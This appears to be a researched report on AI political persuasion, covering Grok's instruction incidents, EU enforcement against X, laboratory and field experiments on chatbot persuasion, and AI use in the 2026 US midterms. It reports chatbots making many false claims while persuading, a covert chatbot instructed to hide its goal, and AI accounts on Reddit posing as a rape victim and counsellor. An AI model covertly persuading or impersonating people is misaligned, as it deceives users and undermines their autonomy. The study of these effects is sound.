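In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about other subjects. xAI said that someone had changed its instructions without authorisation. In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update that had introduced unwanted instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. It withdrew those instructions. The European Commission later asked X for information about the antisemitic posts, according to Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*.

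These episodes show that a few sentences of instructions can change, within hours, what a chatbot tells a very large audience. People noticed because the answers were so crude. If an instruction had made Grok's answers slightly more favorable to one party, users would have struggled to distinguish the change from ordinary variation.

X ranks the feed with a model that predicts what users will do. X adapted its design from Grok-1, a language model that xAI had released to the public. In the published ranking code, the model doesn't evaluate the posts themselves, so new instructions for the Grok chatbot wouldn't automatically change the feed. Separate systems do use Grok to predict whether posts break X's rules, which can affect who sees them. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X has kept these systems private, saying that spammers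 could otherwise learn to evade them.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can now read the ranking formula, its weights and many of the rules for hiding posts. X says that outside researchers trained and ran its scoring system before the August 2026 release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Some users can also download a list of the labels X has put on their accounts and posts. X disclosed much less in January 2026, when it published code without the weights.

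They still can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs. A copy of the ranking model could also behave differently from the one on X's servers if it was trained on different data. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code and let third parties check it against the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). His record on such promises is mixed. He pledged to keep the 2023 code up to date, but X let it become outdated.

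Experiments can get around some of this secrecy. Gauthier and colleagues needed only X's two feed settings and willing users to measure the algorithm's effects. Researchers could repeat the experiment now, and repeating it regularly would reveal changes that X had not announced. This would be easier if X gave outside researchers better access to its data, one of the issues on which the EU has ruled against it.

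### What the EU has decided

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, and to open some of their data to researchers. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the act for a platform of this size. The Commission did not publish its decision, but a committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, describes three breaches:

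- X sold blue "verified" badges without properly checking who the buyers were. Staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application.
- X did not maintain an accessible archive of the advertisements it had shown.
- X restricted researchers' access to public data.

The badges matter for persuasion because X also displays paying subscribers' replies more prominently, so a buyer gets a larger audience as well as a mark of trust. The Commission addressed its decision to Musk personally as well as to three of his companies, on the grounds that he controls them.

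None of the three breaches concerns the political effect of the feed. The Commission has been investigating X's recommendation system since December 2023 and extended the inquiry to the new Grok-based ranking in January 2026, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. On the same day it opened another investigation into Grok, mainly because the chatbot had made sexualised images of women and children from real photographs.

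The Commission has moved faster against TikTok. It has preliminarily found that TikTok's feed breaches the act by drawing users into "rabbit holes" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The Grok investigation was still open in December 2026. By then, X had filed three annual reports on the risks of its service, none of which assessed Grok (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

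## Chatbots in experiments: how they persuade and how far

Unlike a feed algorithm, which chooses among existing posts, a chatbot can write a new argument for each person and answer their objections. In experiments with tens of thousands of people, conversations with chatbots have shifted political attitudes by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, although most of the effect seems to fade within months. Chatbots have also been more persuasive than champion debaters at the same task.

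### The standard experiment

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. Suppose Maria signs up for a paid online study. She reads a statement, such as "The state pension age should rise", and rates her agreement from 0 to 100. Then she exchanges typed messages with a chatbot that the researchers told to argue for the statement. She must reply at least twice and can continue for up to ten turns. Afterwards she rates the statement again.

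Chance decides whether a participant has this conversation or joins a control group, which usually chats with an AI about something neutral. In its simplest form, the result is:

effect = average final rating in the persuasion group − average final rating in the control group

If both groups start at 40, and the persuasion group ends at 54 and the control group at 42, the effect is 12 points. Researchers also adjust for the first ratings, which makes the estimate more precise.

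An effect of 12 points is an average. Everyone might have moved by 12 points, or a fifth of them by 60 and the rest not at all. It doesn't mean that 12% of people changed sides, since someone who moves from 20 to 32 still disagrees with the statement.

### What made chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this design with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The journal *Science* published the study in December 2025. It varied how the researchers built and instructed the chatbots:

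| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's first training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training, the further training that makes a language model behave as its developers want. Among commercial models, whose makers use different post-training, size predicted persuasiveness poorly. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

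For their own post-training, the researchers built the reply-picking software by training a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot. The software helped commercial models much less, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter.

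Personal information added little to a chatbot's persuasiveness, even when it included the user's age, gender, politics and reasons for her view. Meta's advertisers value such data highly, but Meta uses it mainly to decide who sees an advertisement. The experiments assigned users to chatbots at random, so the data could only change the argument each user heard.

The researchers also compared eight instructions to the chatbot. Telling it to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which invites people to talk about their own experiences.

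Talking with GPT-4o also shifted attitudes 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. The larger study is better evidence that conversations persuade more, but it doesn't show that interaction is the reason, because its conversations lasted nine minutes on average and most people can read 200 words in about one.

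### More claims and more false ones

The chatbots were more persuasive in conversations where they made more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between versions of the experiment.

Many of the extra claims were false. Across the study, 81% of claims were accurate, as judged by an AI system whose ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and only 62% were accurate. Under other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The instruction to use facts therefore raised the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about two to more than nine.

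Hackenburg and colleagues think the false claims were mostly a by-product of making so many claims. Conversations with a larger share of false claims were no more persuasive once the team accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. David Rand, who worked on the study, also told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that lies aren't more compelling than the truth.

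The trade-off still matters to anyone who trains a chatbot only to persuade. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the chatbot's claims would be inaccurate.

### Candidates in three elections

Voters usually have firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a pension rule. Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could shift views of candidates too, in a study published in *Nature* the same month. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 2,306 Americans each talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

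The American conversations had only three rounds, and the researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and keep to facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. People who opposed the candidate shifted most. The newspaper Vanguard reports that the pro-Harris chatbot shifted Trump supporters by almost 4 points, and that chatbots in Canada and Poland shifted opponents by up to 10. Rand told the newspaper that about one in 25 people in the United States, and one in 10 in the other two countries, changed how they said they would vote.

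In a related experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points. Americans had heard about Trump for years but probably knew little about the proposal, so a chatbot could give them more new information about it.

Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The comparison favours the chatbots, because their effect was measured by ratings given minutes after a conversation rather than by votes.

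In all three countries, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported the right-leaning candidate. Rand suggested that the models repeat patterns in their training data, since studies have found that right-leaning content on the internet is less accurate.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, compared chatbots with people who had good reason to do well. The four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were typing to a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, the subject was one of ten British policies, and the AI followed the instruction to use facts. The human persuaders came from four groups:

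- Random laypeople: 132 online workers with no preparation.
- Tournament winners: the best 87 of 1,154 online workers, after four rounds of competition.
- Professional canvassers: 19 people from a British fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them.
- Elite debaters: 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions.

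The debaters voted on which policies everyone would argue about, and the researchers paid them for an average of eight hours of preparation. The debaters could also earn a bonus for each conversation and a top prize of £1,000.

| Persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
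| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's mind, and what the AI would have said at any point.

After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which chance could explain. The table understates how much the gap narrowed, because the AI's 4.6-point lead is based on its average over three experiments. Compared only with the AI in the same experiment, the debaters were 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 points behind after it.

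No individual persuader did better than the AI either. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each of 275 persuaders, and the best, a coached debater, was 4 points behind the AI. The AI's lead was larger among participants who initially opposed the policy (8.7 points) than among those who already leaned towards it (3.7 points).

### Why quantity seems to matter

A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, the researchers added an AI that wrote about as much as a debater and waited about 92 seconds before replying.

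The slower AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary one and tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The AI lost its entire lead when it had to be brief. It would probably have kept some of that lead if it had won through better judgement about which arguments to use.

The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Participants rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it, by nearly 12 points on each scale. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell only about half as much. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion.

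But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The debaters' 54% increase was only 1.6 claims, so even after coaching they made fewer than five per conversation. The slower AI made 12 and only tied with them. Either the debaters' claims were more persuasive individually, or each extra claim adds less persuasion than the one before. The limit also left the AI less room for examples and replies to objections, which may have mattered as much as the facts.

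The chat software probably also held the humans back. It blocked pasting to keep out AI-written text, and people couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser who could paste prepared answers might have narrowed the gap.

### Differences between models

Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that more facts always help. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. The subjects were the minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states offer their residents. In the second of two experiments, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side:

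| Model | Overall | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Everyone in this experiment started on the other side, so the overall figures are close to persuasion rates. They are higher than the rates for Fox News and China's new textbooks, but these participants answered within minutes of the conversation.

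The instruction to use facts seemed to make Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect almost in half. Without that instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for example by calling their state representative. Conversations with more of these appeals changed attitudes more, while citing sources and numbers made no clear difference. This doesn't prove that the appeals caused the change, because a chatbot may call for action once someone already seems convinced.

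The amount of information therefore explains much of the AI's lead over humans in the British experiments, but more information doesn't always make a chatbot more persuasive. The models ranked similarly on both issues, with Claude first and Grok last. The ranking may have changed, because the companies have since released newer models.

Chen and colleagues also compared four earlier models with a campaign video about the college fees. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average and the video by 13.5. But the video lasted at most a minute, while a typical conversation had seven turns, so people spent much more time with the chatbots.

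### From attitudes to actions

A campaign usually wants people to do something, such as vote or give money, and a change in attitude may not lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, participants had to open another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

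Changes in attitude didn't predict these shifts in behaviour. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, those that changed attitudes most were no better at producing signatures (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Telling the chatbot to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for an instruction that combined all the techniques.

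This may be because the two effects came from different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who didn't support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from supporters, who didn't need more arguments but may have needed someone to ask them to sign right away.

All eight instructions were fairly effective at getting signatures, which makes any correlation with attitudes harder to detect. Even so, an experiment that measures only attitudes does not reliably show which chatbot would be best at getting people to act.

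In another test in the expert-persuader study, participants talked about Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. The first version of the paper reported that the AI raised donations by 17.2 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.4 pence, and called the AI "nearly 3x" as effective. In a later version, the figures are 21.3 and 6.6 pence, and the ratio is "more than 3x".

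Neither ratio is precise. In the first version, the margin of error for the canvassers' effect ran from zero to 12.8 pence. The AI's lead of 10.8 pence is better established, with a margin of error from 6.4 to 15.1 pence. These are tiny sums, and people may be harder to persuade when a donation would affect their budget. The canvassers also had to type to strangers, so they lacked the rapport they might build face to face.

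### How long the effects last

About a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 British study still showed 36 to 42% of the original shift. In the American election experiment, about a third of the shift remained.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited people from the expert-persuader study to answer the same questions again, five to ten months after most of them had taken part. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The humans' effects had faded too. Among people who received another £1, the earlier conversation did not detectably increase the share they gave to Save the Children.

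The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, and the people who answered it may differ from those who didn't. But the result is consistent with the short-lived effects of television advertising in the Texas governor's race. A campaign could talk to people again just before an election, though nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate or weaken.

### Labels and warnings

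Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. A week earlier, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such a label protects people from persuasion. They gave 1,500 British adults the same chatbot but different information about it:

| What participants saw | Shift in attitude (points) |
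|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label and the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label alone made no difference, probably because 98 to 99% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose halved the effect. The disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal, so the experiment can't show whether the purpose or the concealment made people wary.

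People who saw the full disclosure also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties for it. A campaign therefore has a reason to keep its chatbot's instructions secret unless the law requires it to publish them.

A general warning about chatbots doesn't depend on the campaign being honest. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested warnings that people can instruct a chatbot to persuade and that it may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5%). Telling participants which side the chatbot would take added no measurable protection.

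The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and participants read the warning just before the conversation. A warning or disclosure that people see every day may soon lose its effect.

People may also resist a chatbot they believe takes sides. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports this effect in an experiment where ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics.

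### What the experiments leave out

Researchers paid all these people to take part and required a minimum number of replies. Many participants talked longer than required, so the conversations evidently held their interest. But someone who has agreed to do a survey is easier to engage than someone who gets an unexpected message from a campaign. Suppose a campaign contacts 100,000 voters and 1% agree to talk for 14 minutes. If those 1,000 people shift by 13 points each, the average attitude among all 100,000 moves by 0.13 points. An eight-week field experiment is a better guide to persuasion in everyday life.

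Participants also heard only one side. In an election, a rival could use an equally good chatbot, and the effects of the two might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could still give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

Finally, each conversation dealt with a single policy, candidate or cause. A chatbot that convinces Maria that the pension age should rise has changed her attitude to one policy. She may have learned something about the cost of pensions and still care as much as before about fairness to people in hard jobs. To detect a change in that value, researchers would have to ask her about policies the chatbot never mentioned, and ask again long after the conversation.

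## AI persuasion in everyday use and in elections

A chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views for eight weeks changed their minds very little. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describes a preregistered field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was doing so.
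- Another group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation was roughly as persuasive as those in the earlier American experiments that Kalla helped run, so these participants weren't unusually hard to persuade.

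The covert effect may be zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups' averages would have a margin of error of about ±0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that margin, but probably not enough to distinguish 0.034 from zero.

### Few conversations or weak arguments?

The average effect of a covert chatbot depends on how many people ever hear its arguments:

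average effect = share who discussed the policy × effect on those who did

If everyone in the experiment discussed the policy, the covert arguments were very weak. If only 10% did, the effect on those participants was 0.34 standard deviations, nearly as large as the effect of the open conversation. The average effect alone can't show which case is closer to the truth.

Low exposure probably explains much of the result, because people seldom talk to chatbots about politics. About half of American adults use chatbots, but three weeks before the 2026 elections only 8% of adults were using them for election information, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). That is about one chatbot user in six, and a single economic policy is a narrower subject than an election. If one in six participants had raised the policy,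 the effect on each of them would have been about 0.2 standard deviations.

Concealment itself is unlikely to have weakened the arguments, since neither of two studies found that disclosure made an AI more persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people beforehand that an AI would try to talk them out of conspiracy beliefs made no detectable difference to its effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a chatbot's purpose halved its effect.

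A covert chatbot has less room to argue because it must also answer the user's question. But length may not matter much, since the AI in *Just the Facts* did about as well with half as many words. It did clearly worse only when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. A chatbot that only hinted at its view to avoid notice might therefore lose most of its persuasive power. Some of the covert chatbot's effect may also have faded during the eight weeks, whereas the open conversation came at the end.

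If the covert arguments were good but rare, a chatbot that raised the policy unprompted could be more persuasive, but users might notice and leave. If the arguments were weak, repeating them would add little. The experiment tested only one policy, and people may raise immigration or health care more often, or hold firmer views about them.

### Advertisements made with AI

Political campaigns pay for advertisements because they can't wait for voters to raise a subject. In the 2026 US midterm elections, many ran ads made at least partly with AI. The main count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, which gives its September figures in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Figures for other dates come from WSHU's *A Connecticut report shows uptick in AI campaign ads nationally* (2026), IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge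 Hits US Midterms* (2026) and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* the midterms.

| Period | AI advertisements found | Spending on showing them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 election cycle | | About $50,000 |
| 2026, to May | 33 | About $20 million |
| 2026, to early September | 164 | At least $80 million |
| 2026, to 11 October | 220 | $137 million |
| 2026, to the last weekend before the vote | Nearly 300 | Over $187 million |

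The last figure is about 1.5% of the $12.4 billion that WPP Media forecast for political advertising in these elections. It is almost certainly too low, because researchers can miss an AI advertisement that carries no label, and nearly 70% of those found by September were unlabeled. It also measures how widely sponsors showed the advertisements, not what AI contributed to them. Part of AI's appeal was its price. The advertising producer Fred Davis said a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate.

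NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money spent on the AI-generated ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One ad for Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, showed his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, hiding in a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians, but El-Sayed won. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought such ads were often too absurd to persuade anyone. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, couldn't recall a memorable one, though he found them useful for repeating a campaign's themes.

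These are the impressions of people in the business, and nobody has published an experiment that measured how the advertisements affected votes. Democrats did well across the country, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, so the defeats don't show that the advertisements failed. The defeats also provide little evidence about chatbots, because in most of these advertisements AI supplied the pictures for a one-way message, whereas the chatbots in the experiments answered each person's objections.

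Labelling an advertisement as AI-generated may make it less effective. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a test in which researchers put AI disclaimers on both real and fake videos, and voters trusted the labelled videos significantly less. Sponsors therefore have a reason to omit the label where the law allows.

### Chatbots that text voters

A few campaigns used AI in a way much closer to the laboratory experiments, giving a language model approved material about the candidate and having it exchange text messages with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that such a system can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one though he called himself "personally pretty against AI."

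Most voters didn't reply to the texts. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign's report that 1.7% of the people it texted replied, and that 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. CBS News reports over 3 million texts and 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports a higher reply rate of 5 to 10%, from the company Vector Political. It also gives the range of 10 to 20%, but for people who exchanged at least ten texts, which takes much less commitment than talking for an hour.

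The table follows 100,000 voters through these steps. It assumes that a long conversation changes the vote of one person in ten.

| Step | With 1.7% replying | With 5 to 10% replying |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Reply | 1,700 | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Talk at length | 170 to 340 | 500 to 2,000 |
| Change their vote | 17 to 34 | 50 to 200 |

One in ten is a generous assumption, since the chatbots in the 2024 election experiment changed the stated vote of only about one American in 25, and most of the effect faded within a month. But the calculation leaves out any effect on people who sent only a few replies.

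At the lower reply rate, 3 million texts would change about 500 to 1,000 votes, which could matter in a statewide race as close as Florida's in 2000. A district for the House of Representatives has only about 760,000 residents, and a campaign that texted 500,000 of them would gain 85 to 170 votes.

Candidates may also lose some goodwill by using AI to text voters. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested how people in the United States and the United Kingdom judge such messages. They report that people judged messages less favorably for trying to persuade voters, and less favorably still for using AI to do it.

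### Voters who asked for advice

Some voters sought advice from chatbots on their own initiative. Pew found that 8% of adults used chatbots for election information and that 40% of those users, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. Reuters' *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* quotes a much higher estimate from the head of the National Conference on Citizenship, who said that 25% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. The two surveys evidently used different questions, and Pew's is better documented.

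Campaigns tried to influence chatbots' answers. In a proposal seen by Reuters, consultants told the campaign of Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, how they would make chatbots present him as the best choice on key issues. They would create hundreds of web pages written for AI systems, buy space on websites that chatbots already cite, and post on Reddit. They would then keep changing the material until the chatbots' answers matched his platform. This costs less than talking to each voter, but it works only if the chatbot repeats the material.

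ChatGPT seldom recommended a candidate before the election, according to preliminary results in *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy asked it questions through the accounts of 160 users in five states with close Senate races. When they asked whom to vote for on a particular issue, it named a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. A week after the vote, they asked whom the user should have voted for, and it named one in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. These results suggest that ChatGPT swung few votes by recommending candidates, though an answer can favour a candidate without recommending one.

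### Foreign influence operations

Governments that want to influence another country's voters can use AI to write posts for fake accounts. AI companies can see some of this, because the operators use their products. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on such operations from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli writes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, apparently because real people weren't replying.

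Outside observers found much the same in 2026. The network analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts active on X before the midterms drew most of their attention from within their own circles. CNA also reports that US intelligence agencies saw attempts by Russia, Iran and others to sway voters, but judged them minimal.

Threat reports are biased because they cover only the operations that someone caught. A clumsy operation is easier to catch than a skilful one, and an AI company can't see what people do with freely available models on their own computers. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told CNA that some attempts may come to light much later, partly because the people targeted have reasons to keep quiet. The reports therefore show that cheap AI text doesn't guarantee an audience, but they can't show that every operation failed.

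### The covert test on Reddit

In one of the few live tests of covert AI persuasion, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind, which gives a rough public record of who persuades.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract by the Zurich team, describes a field experiment on whether people could use AI to manipulate public opinion. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the AI accounts performed at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. OpenAI had put GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile in a safer test, in which contractors rated arguments written for the same kind of discussion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a contractor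 can rate an argument highly without being persuaded by it.

The AI also posed as people such as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's users had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and some were discussing painful subjects with what they thought was a person with the same experience. After a public outcry, the researchers abandoned plans to publish the study in full.

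The ethical objections to the study are strong, because the researchers deceived people who had no chance to opt out. Linch agrees that it was unethical but thinks the deception makes it more realistic, since people who use AI to manipulate others will lie too.

The claimed success is harder to judge because visitors to the forum have asked for counterarguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. A delta is also a public gesture and doesn't show whether the new opinion lasted. The test supports the laboratory finding that AI can argue well with people willing to listen, including when they think they are talking to a person.

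### Does laboratory persuasion carry over?

Three writers argued in the autumn of 2026 that AI's persuasiveness in experiments mostly hasn't carried over to the real world. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, says that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for a study may not hold their views very strongly. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, places AI's overall persuasive ability between a typical person's and a typical professional's, and admits relying more on an impression of real-world effects than on the experiments.

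David Rand, who worked on several of the laboratory studies, also says that getting people to engage with a chatbot is a high bar, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The disagreement is therefore more about how often the experiments' conditions occur elsewhere than about whether the experiments are right. Kalla's experiment, published after all three essays, is stronger evidence for the sceptics than the election is, because it compared the two conditions directly.

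Chatbots may be worth their cost to a campaign even if few voters engage with them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for both the cost of reaching voters and the chance of persuading them. Simon reports their estimate as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. If a text costs three cents, sending 100,000 would cost $3,000, and changing 17 to 34 votes would cost $88 to $176 each. A campaign might find that worthwhile, but the number of people it can text could limit how many votes it changes.

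### What the polls can show

Tadepalli also argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, there should have been a late swing towards the Republicans, who bought most of the AI advertisements, and the polls would have missed part of it. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many other reasons. Pollsters may misjudge who will vote, or one party's supporters may be less willing to answer. Suppose AI advertisements gained the Republicans half a point after the last polls, but pollsters' mistakes about turnout had made the polls underestimate Democratic support by 4.5 points. The polls would still have underestimated Democrats by four points.

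Timing is also a problem, because sponsors had spent $80 million on AI advertisements by early September, and any votes those changed would already have appeared in the October polls. The polls are evidence against a huge late effect, but they can't detect a small one. A better test would compare similar areas that received more and fewer AI advertisements, and randomly choosing which areas received them would be better still.

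### Hidden influence and narrow margins

One argument from people who still expect AI to influence elections is that hidden influence leaves little trace. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that only the user sees a private conversation, so journalists can't expose it as they could a misleading television advertisement. That is a good reason to doubt that a lack of reported manipulation means chatbots are safe. But Kalla measured people's attitudes directly, so a large hidden effect would have appeared in the results.

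Another reply is that campaigns are still learning. In the American Association of Political Consultants' *2026 Member Survey* (2026), 37% of consultants named summarising or analysing large amounts of text among AI's most valuable uses, while only 16% named generating creative content such as videos. Steinhauser expects AI advertisements to be indistinguishable from others by 2028 and to target individuals based on their online behaviour. More realistic images would remove one reason for distrust, but they wouldn't make people answer a text message, and personal information added little to chatbots' persuasiveness in the experiments.

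The reply that AI could change the result of a close election is more convincing. A policy brief from Mila, a Canadian AI institute, warns that covert manipulation by AI could do this. About half of American adults use chatbots. If every chatbot raised the same party's share of its users' votes by one percentage point, that party's overall share would rise by about half a point, assuming users vote at the same rate as everyone else. That is similar in size to the effect of Fox News on the 2000 election.

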